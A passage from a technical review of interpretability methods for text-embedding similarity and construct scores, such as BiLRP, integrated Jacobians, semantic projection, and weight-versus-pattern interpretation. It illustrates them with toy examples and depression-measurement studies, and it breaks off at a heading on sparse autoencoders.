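$$e(A)\cdot e(B)=\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j b_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}a_i\cdot b_j$$

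| | B's first word (1, 1) | B's second word (0, −1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first word (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A's second word (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | −2 | 1 |

A's second word has a total of zero, so deleting it would leave the score at 1, and a list of important words would omit it. But it takes part in the two largest interactions in the table, which cancel out. Its interaction with B's first word adds 2 to the score, and its interaction with B's second word subtracts 2. Deleting B's second word would raise the score to 3, and A's second word would contribute 2 of that.

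The pair contributions determine the totals, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) gives the general rule for calculating the attributions of single features from those of pairs. The pair contributions can't be calculated from the totals, because the same totals would also fit a table with 0 and 1 in the top row and 3 and −3 in the bottom row.

Giving both texts to an ordinary attribution method as one long input doesn't help either. One common method multiplies each input by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that input. In this example, it gives the four words their interaction totals of 1, 0, 3 and −2. These add up to 2, twice the actual score, because the method counts each interaction once for each text. Opitz and colleagues conclude that explaining a similarity score requires second-order attributions, which assign numbers to pairs of features.

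### Giving each token its own share of the embedding

Every layer of a real encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embedding is not a sum of fixed word vectors. Although their published formulas look different, the main methods for explaining similarity all handle this by calculating a contribution vector for each token, which is the token's share of the finished embedding. If $u_i$ is the contribution vector of a token in one text and $v_j$ that of a token in the other, the attribution of the pair is $u_i\cdot v_j$, as in the table. The methods differ in how they calculate these vectors and in how closely the vectors add up to the embedding.

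The simplest of them is Hessian × Product, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, use as a baseline. Let $x$ contain all the coordinates of the token vectors that enter the encoder for one text, and $x'$ those for the other, so that the score is $y=e(x)\cdot e(x')$. A pair of coordinates receives the attribution

$$R_{kl}=x_k\,x'_l\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_k\,\partial x'_l}=\Big(x_k\frac{\partial e(x)}{\partial x_k}\Big)\cdot\Big(x'_l\frac{\partial e(x')}{\partial x'_l}\Big)$$

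The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, and the one used here measures how strongly the score responds when both coordinates change together. It splits into two factors because $x$ affects only the first embedding and $x'$ only the second. Each factor is an input multiplied by its gradient, and summing the factors over a token's coordinates gives that token's contribution vector.

These attributions add up to the score if doubling the input always doubles the embedding. Some networks meet this condition, but even a single neuron can violate it. Suppose a neuron outputs $x-1$ when $x$ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. At $x=3$ its output is 2 and its gradient is 1, so input times gradient gives 3, which is more than the output.

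Transformers violate the condition more seriously because they contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector does not change the result, so input times gradient adds up to practically zero across this step, whatever its output. The method also relies on gradients, which become large and erratic in networks with many layers.

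BiLRP, the method that Eberle and colleagues propose instead, doesn't rely on raw gradients. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from an output and hands its value back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $q_{jk}$:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{i}q_{ik}}\,R_k$$

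If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 2, LRP assigns them relevances of 3 and −1. A variant gives positive weights extra influence, set by a parameter $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, the positive contribution counts double, and the shares become 2.4 and −0.4. They still add up to 2, but large positive and negative numbers cancel less. BiLRP applies LRP separately to every coordinate of both embeddings, then combines the results into pair attributions. In the networks that Eberle and colleagues studied, BiLRP with $\gamma=0$ is identical to Hessian × Product.

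Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to text encoders with three changes to the backward calculation. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, computes a weighted sum

$$y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is a token's current vector and $p_{ij}$ the weight that position $j$ gives it. The weights themselves depend on the tokens, but Vasileiou and Eberle treat them as constants. They do the same with the standard deviation in layer normalisation, which makes that step linear and lets relevance pass through it. For GELU, the curved function inside BERT's layers, they assign relevance in proportion to the neurons' activations. The encoder's embeddings and scores don't change, only the explanation does. The attributions then keep a regular relation to the output, apart from a gap due to the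 encoder's bias terms, which are constants that belong to no word.

A word can influence an embedding through its own contribution or by changing how much attention other words receive. Treating attention weights as constants ignores the second effect. If "hardly" in "I hardly sleep" worked mainly by drawing attention away from "sleep", the rule would not attribute that effect to "hardly".

### Integrated Jacobians

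The neuron that outputs $x-1$ shows another way to repair Hessian × Product. The gradient at $x=3$ gives the wrong answer because it ignores the stretch between 0 and 1 where the neuron is inactive. Over the whole stretch from 0 to 3 the gradient averages ⅔, and 3 × ⅔ is 2, the correct output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, applies this idea to any differentiable model $f$. It needs a reference input $r$ that carries no information, and averages the gradient along a straight line from $r$ to the actual input $a$:

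$$f(a)-f(r)=\sum_k(a_k-r_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\big(r+\alpha(a-r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs, a property known as completeness.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended the method to similarity scores. ("Siamese" means that both texts pass through the same encoder.) An encoder has many outputs, one for each coordinate of the embedding, so in place of a gradient there is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Averaging it along the line from the reference $r_a$ to the text $a$ gives an integrated Jacobian $J_a$, for which $e(a)-e(r_a)=J_a(a-r_a)$. Doing the same for the other text and taking the dot product yields

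$$\sum_{k,l}(a-r_a)_k\,(J_a^\top J_b)_{kl}\,(b-r_b)_l=\big(e(a)-e(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(e(b)-e(r_b)\big)$$

Each term on the left belongs to a pair of input coordinates, one from each text. Two texts of 12 tokens each, with 768 coordinates per token, produce about 85 million terms. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a readable 12-by-12 matrix. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over $N$ points on the line, and the attributions become more accurate as $N$ grows.

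The right-hand side isn't yet the similarity score. Writing $f(a,b)$ for $e(a)\cdot e(b)$ and multiplying out gives

$$f(a,b)-f(a,r_b)-f(r_a,b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

Möller and colleagues change the model so that the last three terms become zero. For each text, their reference is an equally long sequence of padding tokens, the blanks that fill up short inputs. They subtract the reference's embedding from the text's, which makes the reference's own embedding the zero vector. Because cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, they use the dot product instead. The subtraction changes the similarities between texts, so they then fine-tune the encoder on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

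They describe the loss of accuracy as modest. With an MPNet encoder, the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings fell from .876 to .859. But the exact attributions add up to the dot product, for which the adjusted model's correlation was only .826. A more important drawback for psychologists is that the explanation applies to the adjusted encoder, so it would not explain depression scores already computed with the original one.

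Opitz and colleagues report that a 2024 follow-up by Möller's group computes approximate attributions for unmodified encoders, and that these agree reasonably well with the exact ones. The attributions still add up to the four-term expression, but the approximation treats them as explaining $f(a,b)$ alone. These two quantities can differ considerably. If two texts have a cosine of .8 with each other and each has a cosine of .3 with a shared reference, the four-term expression is .8 − .3 − .3 + 1 = 1.2, while $f(a,b)$ is .8. The attributions explain how similar the texts are when measured from the reference, which may be useful to know but is different from their cosine with each other.

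The derivation also works for two different encoders. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) applies it to models that match images with captions, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compares such attributions with where people look. The derivation doesn't work for cross-encoders, which read both texts together, because their derivatives don't split into two factors.

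### What the calculation costs

BiLRP and integrated Jacobians need one backward pass through the encoder for each embedding coordinate of each text. With 768 coordinates, a pair of texts takes 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. Integrated Jacobians repeat these passes at each of the $N$ points along the line, though many of them can run in parallel.

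Since the contribution vectors of a text don't depend on what it is compared with, researchers can reuse them. Comparing the texts of Plank and colleagues' 601 patients with the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory involves 12,621 pairs but only 622 texts. At a minute per text, processing each text once takes about ten hours, while reprocessing both texts for every pair would take more than two weeks. Shrinking the embedding also reduces the computing needed. Eberle and colleagues randomly projected an image network's embedding onto 100 dimensions and still got sufficiently detailed explanations.

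### Matching the final token vectors

All this effort may seem unnecessary for an encoder that averages its token vectors. If $h_i$ and $h'_j$ are the final vectors of the tokens in two texts of $n$ and $m$ tokens, then

$$e(A)\cdot e(B)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}h_i\cdot h'_j$$

This is a complete decomposition into pairs, and it takes no derivatives. But each $h_i$ already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a high number for one position could reflect any word in it.

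Möller and colleagues attributed the same similarity scores to token vectors at several layers of the MPNet encoder, and the results depended on the layer. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. Its contribution was negative at layers 7 and 11, but attributions to the output layer did not show the effect. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38% of the attributions to layer 11 were negative, compared with about 5% at the output. Presumably the last layer had already spread the effect of "poorly" over neighbouring tokens. The vectors at layers 7 and 11 also contain context, so an attribution to one of them describes a position in the sentence more than the word there. Attributions to the input words would avoid this problem, but for this encoder they were still inaccurate with 2,500 interpolation points.

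Some systems skip the single embedding and match final token vectors directly. ColBERT, which its developers designed for document search, takes each token of a query, finds the most similar token in the document, and adds up these best matches. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) gives the formula for two texts $a$ and $p$:

$$s(a,p)=\sum_i\max_j\cos\big(h^a_i,h^p_j\big)$$

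BERTScore, a measure for evaluating machine translation, matches words in both directions and combines the two averages. With dot products for simplicity, the best matches in B for the two words of toy text A score 1 and 2, for a total of 3. In the other direction, the best matches score 2 and 0, for a total of 2. The similarity of the embeddings was 1. Neither total includes the clash of −2, because matching keeps only the best partner of each word. This omission might be harmless in a search engine, but a measure of depression should reflect that "rested" contradicts "exhausted".

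The matched pairs faithfully explain ColBERT's own score, which is computed only from them. They don't explain the cosine between two averaged embeddings. Even in ColBERT, they aren't matches between words, because each token's embedding also carries context from the rest of the text. Opitz and colleagues warn that this mixing could make such alignments misleading.

### Nouns, verbs and repeated words

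Researchers have used these methods mainly to find out which kinds of words encoders rely on. Möller and colleagues sorted the token pairs of each sentence pair by the size of their attributions. The largest 5% accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The largest contributions often overshoot the score or have the wrong sign, and many small ones correct them. Reducing the standard deviation to 5% requires 78% of the pairs. Highlighting the three most important word pairs in a patient's text therefore may not explain the score.

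Nouns and verbs were the most common parts of speech among the largest attributions. Vasileiou and Eberle found a similar pattern when they used BiLRP to explain the similarity of 1,379 sentence pairs from captions, headlines and forums. They added up the attributions for each combination of parts of speech. For a Sentence-BERT model, noun pairs contributed most, and noun-verb pairs also ranked near the top.

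These sums depend on how often a combination occurs as well as on how much the model relies on it, and nouns are common in captions and headlines. When Vasileiou and Eberle averaged over occurrences instead, rare combinations stood out, and Sentence-BERT reacted strongly to matching interjections, such as a "yes" or a "no" in both sentences. So the attributions alone don't establish that encoders give nouns more weight. Nikolaev and Padó's template experiment is better evidence, because it controlled how many nouns and verbs each sentence had. The two kinds of study support each other, although they used different sentences and partly different encoders.

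Tokens that aren't words contribute a surprising amount to similarity scores. BERT places a marker at the end of each sentence. When sentence vectors were made by averaging BERT's token vectors without further training, the pair formed by the two sentences' end markers contributed more than any combination of parts of speech. Every text has this marker, so it can hardly help distinguish similar texts from dissimilar ones. It may be one source of the component that all embeddings share. The pair contributed much less in Sentence-BERT, but pairs of a noun and an end marker were still among the largest contributors.

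Vasileiou and Eberle also found a good deal of plain word matching. In 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, the word pairs that contributed most to high similarity scores included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer" for Sentence-BERT, and "tumor" with "tumor" for BERT. Such matching works when two sentences are similar, but all the models they tested made larger errors on dissimilar sentences, where shared vocabulary is misleading. In other examples, a multilingual BERT model scored sentences as too similar because it matched words that were only related, such as "clothing" with "shirt" or "train" with "waiting".

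The multilingual model also weighted words differently across languages. For one pair of English sentences, it relied on the match between "eating" and "eating". For the German translation, it gave the verb less weight and the match between "eine" and "eine" ("a") more. When one sentence was English and the other German, matches between nouns and between verbs both lost weight, and correlations with human ratings fell from between .47 and .59 to between .25 and .36. This model was not trained for sentence similarity, so the result is weak evidence about the encoder that Plank and colleagues applied to German patients. Still, it is a reason to check whether a bilingual encoder computes its scores in the same way in both languages before comparing them.

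Negation would probably worry psychologists most. In one encouraging case from Möller and colleagues, the adjusted MPNet encoder related "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. But Opitz and colleagues cite the 2024 follow-up as one of several studies indicating that similarity models are not sensitive enough to negation, which is consistent with the results for reverse-keyed items. None of the attribution studies used psychological texts, so there is no direct evidence about which words most affect the similarity score between a person's description of their mood and a questionnaire item.

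### Embedding models made from large language models

Most of these results come from BERT-sized encoders, whereas many recent embedding models, including the Qwen3 model in the Big Five study, are adapted from large language models. In such a language model, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. Only the final token has access to the whole text, so developers usually append an end marker and use its final vector as the embedding (*Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*, 2026).

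Decomposing the output layer is useless in a model that takes the end marker's vector as the whole embedding instead of averaging over tokens, because the entire similarity would go to one pair of end markers. Explaining the score requires tracing it back to earlier layers, through the attention weights that BiLRP treats as constants. The computation also grows, since an embedding with 4,096 coordinates takes 8,192 backward passes per pair of texts, each through billions of parameters.

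Vasileiou and Eberle included one GPT-type encoder, SGPT, but it has only 125 million parameters and averages its token vectors. On the biomedical sentences, its explanations looked quite different from those of the BERT models. The word pairs that contributed most to high similarities included "miR-126" (a molecule that regulates genes) with "reports", and "regulated" with "of". Vasileiou and Eberle infer that SGPT is better at matching the specialised vocabulary that matters for the task. Its similarities agreed slightly better with expert ratings than Sentence-BERT's did (.70 versus .67), but the difference is small for 100 pairs. "Regulated" and "of" also don't obviously match. Another possible explanation is that a word like "of" in a GPT-type model accumulates information about the preceding words, and some of the attribution goes to that word.

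*A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) feeds a text's embedding into the part of the underlying language model that normally predicts the next word. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the most probable tokens included "disease", "birds" and the fragment "suscept". This gives a quick impression of what an embedding contains, including words that the text never used. But it doesn't show which words of the text produced that content or how much each word contributed to a similarity score.

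*VISTA* (2026) avoids gradients. One part of the method deletes a token, embeds the text again, and measures how much the embedding's direction changes. This also works for models that researchers can query but whose weights they can't access. However, the change in direction can differ from the deletion's effect on the text's similarity to another text. In the toy example, the embedding has a cosine of .89 to the original after A's first word is deleted, and .45 after its second word is deleted. The second word is more important by this measure, yet deleting it doesn't change the dot product with B. A researcher interested in depression should therefore measure the change in the depression score, not the change in the embedding.

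Progress in explaining large models has been slow compared with their spread. *IMRNNs* (2026) describes interpretability as largely unaddressed for the text-embedding models used in document search.

### Explaining a construct score

Scores for psychological constructs are easier to explain than similarities between two arbitrary texts, because one side of the comparison stays fixed. Once a researcher has chosen a construct direction $c$, the quantity $c\cdot e(t)$ is a function of a single text, and ordinary attribution applies. With integrated gradients and a reference $r$,

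$$c\cdot e(t)-c\cdot e(r)=\sum_i c\cdot u_i$$

where $u_i$ is again the contribution vector of token $i$. The software doesn't have to compute the whole vector, since it can differentiate the single number $c\cdot e(t)$ directly. That takes one backward pass per point on the line instead of one for every embedding coordinate, which makes the calculation practical even for large models.

For an item-centroid score, the dot product is the average of the text's similarities with the items $q_1,\dots,q_m$:

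$$c\cdot e(t)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e(q_j)\cdot e(t)$$

A word's attribution is likewise the average of its attributions for the separate items. For the text "Most days I can't see the point of getting up", single-input attribution might show that "getting up" contributed a lot to the score. Pair attributions could also show that this contribution came from matching an item about sleep, while "can't see the point" matched one about pessimism. This matters because a mattress review could match the sleep item in the same way.

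For an anchored score, a word's attribution is its average across the presence items minus its average across the absence items. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) introduced a similar method, mostly for images. It measures how much more similar an example is to a reference set than to a "foil" set, then applies existing attribution methods to that difference. With depression anchors, the attributions could show whether the many negations in Plank and colleagues' absence items make "not" lower a patient's score.

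The supervised score $b+w\cdot e(t)$ works the same way with $c=w$, except that the attributions add up to $w\cdot e(t)-w\cdot e(r)$ rather than the full score. The remainder, $b+w\cdot e(r)$, is the score the regression would give to the reference, and it isn't attributed to any word. If the reference scores 12 on a depression scale and a text scores 20, the words account for 8 points. A reference with a different score would change that total.

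When a paragraph's score is the average of its sentences' scores, as in Luongo and colleagues' study, explaining it by sentence rather than by token requires no special method. Each sentence contributes its own score divided by the number of sentences. These contributions add up exactly to the paragraph's score, and sentences are often long enough to make sense by themselves, unlike many single tokens.

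Most published construct scores use the cosine, which also divides by the length of the text's embedding. Suppose the toy text A has the embedding (1, 2) and the construct direction is (1, 0). The dot product is 1, and the cosine is 1 divided by $\sqrt5$, or .45. A's second word, (0, 2), is at right angles to the construct direction, so it adds nothing to the dot product. Without that word, the embedding would be (1, 0) and the cosine would be 1, so the word more than halves the score by making the embedding longer.

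There are at least two ways to explain the .45. Dividing the dot-product contributions by the length of the embedding gives the two words .45 and 0, which add up to the cosine but treat the length as fixed. Multiplying each word's vector by the gradient of the cosine gives .36 and −.36. These numbers reflect the second word's effect, but they add up to zero because doubling an embedding doesn't change its cosine. Both answers are valid, so a published explanation needs to state which one it gives. If a patient adds two sentences about a divorce, the item-centroid score could fall even though neither sentence points away from depression, and the first method would assign both sentences zero. Luongo and colleagues' formula doesn't divide by the length of the text's embedding, so their scores avoid this ambiguity.

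## What does a direction fitted to a construct stand for?

Word attributions can show that "can't see the point" raised a patient's score along a construct direction $w$, but not whether $w$ stands for depression, bad news or talk about illness. Nobody can tell that by looking at its 1,024 numbers, so researchers compare $w$ with vectors whose meaning is clearer, such as those of single words, rating scales or questionnaire items.

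### Axes between opposite words

A direction is easiest to interpret when it is built from words. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) drew axes between opposites in GloVe, which gives every word one fixed vector. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. The position of "horse" along this axis estimates how big horses are. Anchored scores use the same subtraction with whole questionnaire items.

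They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size, against ratings from about 25 people each. The median correlation was .47, but the results varied widely. The correlation was .94 for first names by gender and −.15 for world cities by cost, and a quarter of the combinations were below .21. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this variation, since the median reliability of the ratings was .94. An axis between two sensible opposites may therefore fail to order things as people do, and one that works for one category may fail for another, as the intelligence axis did.

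Both ends of the axis are necessary. When Grand and colleagues used only the "large" words or only the "small" words, the median correlation fell to .06.

The choice of words also matters more than one might expect. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in the preprint *Semantic projection*, compared each of a feature's nine lines with the average of the other eight and found a mean cosine of only .53, versus about .10 between different features. Even .53 overstates the agreement, because the nine lines reuse the same six words. If the six vectors were equally long and all equally similar to one another, there would be no size axis to find, but the reuse alone would still produce a cosine of .43.

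### From a regression to a list of words

Many constructs have no obvious pair of opposite words. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, fits the direction to data instead, with a method called the Supervised Semantic Differential. Each text $i$ becomes a vector $x_i$, a weighted average of its words' GloVe vectors in which rare words count more. Principal component analysis then finds the $K$ directions in which the texts vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, the steps are

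$$z_i=P^\top x_i,\qquad y_i\approx b+\beta\cdot z_i,\qquad w=\frac{P\beta}{\lVert P\beta\rVert}$$

The first step compresses each text to $K$ numbers, the second fits an ordinary regression of the outcome $y_i$ on those numbers, and the third maps the coefficients back into the space of the word embeddings. Plisiecki can then look up the 100 words nearest to each end of $w$ and sort them into clusters. The cosine between two constructs' directions also makes it possible to compare the constructs, even if nobody took both tests.

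Plisiecki used people's ratings of 13,915 words to fit directions for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to in control), which served as reference axes. The fitted values correlated with the ratings at .73 for valence, .58 for arousal and .67 for dominance. Plisiecki then fitted a direction for each of 27 emotions, using about 58,000 Reddit comments that raters had labelled, and removed what all 27 had in common.

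The emotions lined up on valence much as theory predicts, from love (.59) and excitement (.57) down to embarrassment (−.48) and annoyance (−.51). Dominance added little, because it correlated .96 with valence across the emotions. On arousal, fear (.29) and anger (.26) were near the top, as expected, but excitement scored .00. The arousal axis may not capture pleasant excitement well, because the words nearest its aroused end include many like "rage", "horrific" and "murder", while those nearest its calm end include "shelf", "drawer" and "cottage".

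For personality, the texts were the items of a 300-item Big Five inventory, and the outcome was each item's correlation with the trait score among 307,313 people. Conscientiousness fell in a pleasant, calm and dominant region, and neuroticism in an unpleasant, aroused and submissive one. Plisiecki considers these placements coherent. The nearest words fit the traits less well. One cluster at the high end of conscientiousness contains "high-quality", "robust" and "sturdy", which describe products more naturally than people. The low end of extraversion has "efficiently", "smoothly" and "properly", which Plisiecki calls an artefact of GloVe's training text.

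The 307,313 respondents don't help much here, because the regression for each trait is fitted to only 60 short texts. For conscientiousness, it used 20 components and reached a correlation of .72, but 20 random predictors would be expected to reach about .58. The agreeableness regression was not distinguishable from chance. Averaged word vectors also handle negation badly. An item such as "I don't talk a lot" correlates negatively with extraversion, so the regression may associate "talk" with introversion.

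Plisiecki accepts the more basic limit that the method captures the meaning of "construct measurement language, not the latent construct in isolation". For instance, items about sympathy mention other people's suffering, which can make the trait look unpleasant.

### Word clouds

The words nearest to a direction come from the model's whole vocabulary, so participants may never have used them. A word cloud shows the participants' own words that occur more often in high-scoring texts than in low-scoring ones, or the reverse.

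Plank and colleagues consider word clouds useful but too coarse, because a transformer responds to combinations of words. A word cloud counts the "sad" in "I'm not sad, just tired" the same as any other "sad". It also doesn't show patterns such as grammatical errors, which could reveal a writer's education.

A cloud can also include words that have no effect on the score. If people who write "hopeless" also tend to mention their doctor, both words will appear, although deleting "doctor" from every text might not change the scores. The cloud describes the texts that get high scores, and the attribution methods in the previous section are better suited to finding which words produced those scores.

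### Comparing learned directions with questionnaires

Plank and colleagues propose checking whether a regression has learned to detect depression by comparing directions rather than single words. If it has, its coefficients should point in roughly the same direction as the questionnaire items. In their study of symptom descriptions, Reddit users and clinic patients, they computed the cosine between every pair of directions.

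| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Learned directions in general | .07 to .23 |
| Ridge and partial least squares, same texts | .76 to .94 |
| Item-centroid and anchored | .15 |
| Questionnaire-based and learned, in general | .10 to .17 |
| Anchored and partial least squares, symptom descriptions | .66 |

Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually have a cosine between −.06 and .06, so even the low values are a little above chance. The cosine between the two questionnaire-based directions may be only .15 because position on the construct makes up little of the centroid. Suppose the presence items average $g+t+p$ (common part, topic and position on the construct) and the absence items average $g+t-p$. The anchored direction is the difference between these averages, $2p$. If $p$ is at right angles to $g+t$, a cosine of .15 means that position makes up about 2% of the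 squared length of the presence items' centroid.

The partial least squares score fitted to symptom descriptions also transferred to the other two collections about as well as the questionnaire-based scores did. From this and the .66, Plank and colleagues conclude that this model comes close to measuring depression and doesn't just predict it from things that accompany it.

But their results also show that the cosine between two directions is a poor guide to how similar the scores are. They report the .66 as the one exception among the questionnaire-based and learned pairs, so the ridge direction fitted to the same symptom descriptions presumably had a cosine of .17 or less with the anchored one. Yet the ridge and anchored scores of the 500 participants correlated at .87. This can happen because embeddings vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two vectors can differ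 greatly along the directions with little variation without changing anyone's score much.

### Weights are not patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why regression coefficients can look so unlike the signal they are used to detect. They wrote about brain recordings, where researchers often assumed that a sensor with a large weight was picking up the mental process of interest. Their simplest counterexample uses two sensors and also applies to an embedding with two coordinates.

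Suppose $s$ is how hopeless a text is and $d$ is how much it talks about work. The two are unrelated, and $d$ varies twice as much as $s$ (standard deviations of 2 and 1). The coordinates are

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

and the questionnaire measures $s$ without error. Least-squares regression finds the weights $(1,-1)$, because $x_1-x_2=s$. The second coordinate gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains nothing about hopelessness. Its job is to cancel the talk about work in the first.

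Haufe and colleagues distinguish these weights from the pattern, which shows how the coordinates change when the construct changes. If a text becomes more hopeless and its topic stays the same, only $x_1$ rises, so the pattern is $(1,0)$. An anchored direction would also be $(1,0)$ if the presence and absence items match on topic. Partial least squares with one component would give the same direction, because its direction is proportional to the coordinates' covariances with the outcome, which are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

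| Method | Direction | Cosine with the anchored direction | Score's correlation with hopelessness | Score's correlation with topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, −1) | .71 | 1.00 | .00 |
| One-component partial least squares | (1, 0) | 1.00 | .45 | .89 |

The direction that matches the questionnaire perfectly gives a score that is mostly about work, while the one that matches it less well measures hopelessness perfectly. As the penalty in ridge regression grows, the fitted direction moves from the one in the first row towards the one in the second.

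A formula converts any set of weights into the corresponding pattern:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the model's score, divided by the score's variance. For the weights $(1,-1)$, the formula gives the correct result, $(1,0)$.

Haufe and colleagues tried the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The raw weights of a standard classifier correlated .44 with the true pattern on average. A ridge-type penalty raised this only to .76, so penalizing the weights did not turn them into patterns. After conversion, the correlations were between .96 and .99.

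Whether to use the weights or the pattern depends on the question. The weights correctly show how the score responds when a text changes, so they are the right vector for word attributions. In the example, raising $x_2$ alone does lower the score. The pattern shows how texts with high scores tend to differ from other texts, which is closer to what people mean when they ask what a direction stands for.

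Plank and colleagues compared the regression's stored coefficients with the questionnaire vectors, so for ridge regression they compared weights with something more like a pattern. Converting the ridge weights to a pattern first would make the comparison fairer. They also standardised the embedding coordinates before fitting, which changes the units of the coefficients and can change the cosines, unless the coefficients are converted back.

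The nearest words in Plisiecki's study have a similar problem, because they are nearest to a weight vector. This is easy to fix. Principal components are uncorrelated, so multiplying each coefficient in $\beta$ by the variance of its component, before mapping back, gives the pattern. It would be useful to know whether "efficiently" and "smoothly" are still among the nearest words after that step.

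### What a cosine of .66 can show

The partial least squares direction is roughly the average embedding of descriptions by people with high questionnaire scores minus the average for people with low scores. The anchored direction is similarly the difference between presence and absence items. A cosine of .66 between the two directions therefore means that depressed and non-depressed participants' descriptions differ in much the same way as the two sets of items do.

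This match is useful evidence that the regression did not rely mainly on something far removed from the items' content. But the prompt led many participants to deny having symptoms, so a match was to be expected, and part of it could come from the negation that these denials share with the absence items. There was no such match in the Reddit and clinic texts, where nobody had asked the writers to say whether symptoms were present or absent.

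The cosine also can't rule out a confounder such as gender. For example, an embedding might have one coordinate for hopelessness and another for the writer's gender, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of .2. Their covariances with hopelessness are then 1 and .6, so one-component partial least squares produces the direction $(1,.6)$. Its cosine with the hopelessness axis is .86, well above the .66 that Plank and colleagues found. But the resulting score correlates .61 with hopelessness and .90 with gender.

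The numbers are invented, and standardising the coordinates would largely fix this example. That might not be enough for a real embedding, where clues to gender may add up across hundreds of coordinates. Converting weights to patterns doesn't help either because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a pattern includes everything correlated with the process under study.

### Information that is present but not used

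Probing shows what information an embedding contains. A researcher fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to predict a property of a text or word from its embedding, then tests the model on new cases. If the model predicts gender well, the embedding contains clues to gender.

In *Where meaning lives*, the broadest such study of psychological features so far, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten language models for 58 features of words, including valence, concreteness and the age at which people learn a word. At every layer, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the words' ratings, then repeated it with the ratings shuffled among the words. They subtracted the shuffled result from the real one and called the difference selectivity.

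For every feature, selectivity peaked before the model's final layer. Construct scores usually come from final-layer embeddings, but the loss from using late layers was modest. Selectivity over the last fifth of the layers averaged .05 to .07 below its peak. In the five encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth for about 7% of features when judged by selectivity, but for about 30% when judged by plain explained variance. Putting a word in a sentence to obtain its embedding raised median selectivity by .11, a larger difference than the loss in the late layers.

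Shuffling the labels shows that a probe does better than chance, but not that it relies on the intended feature. People learn common words early, so a probe for the age at which words are learned might rely on word frequency instead. Shuffling the ages also breaks their link with frequency, so the probe would still pass the test. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that they don't fully separate features that overlap like this. A probe for depression could likewise pass by relying on gender.

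They also caution that a model may not use the information a probe finds. The hopelessness example shows how this can happen with a construct score. A probe would detect the topic perfectly, since $x_2$ is the topic. The least-squares score, $x_1-x_2$, doesn't depend on the topic, even though it gives $x_2$ a large weight. The partial least squares score gives $x_2$ no weight and is mostly topic. Deleting $x_2$ to remove the topic would therefore turn the first score into the second and raise its correlation with the topic from 0 to .89.

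## Can an embedding be split into features that people can read?

In the hopelessness example, one coordinate represented only talk about work. Coordinates in real embeddings rarely have a single meaning like this, so researchers who want readable parts have to either split an existing embedding into learned features or train a new embedding whose parts have known meanings from the start. A new embedding produces new scores, so only the first approach can explain existing scores.

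### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the cosines between them, so training on cosines doesn't push an encoder to line up concepts with coordinates. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) tested the readability of the 768 coordinates in SimLM, an encoder for document search. They took the nine passages with the highest values on a coordinate, added a random passage, and asked a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to pick out the random one. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So the coordinates aren't meaningless, but the nine passages often had too little in common for the random one to stand out.

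Networks may also represent more concepts than they have coordinates, an idea known as superposition. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates but must represent sadness, sleep and work. It could give them three directions spread evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−.5, .87) and (−.5, −.87). Every concept then changes the first coordinate, so that coordinate has no single meaning. If a text involves only one of the three concepts, the embedding's direction still shows which one. But a text about both sleep and work gets the embedding (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of sadness. Superposition therefore works well only if each text involves few of the concepts the model can represent.

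### Sparse autoencoders

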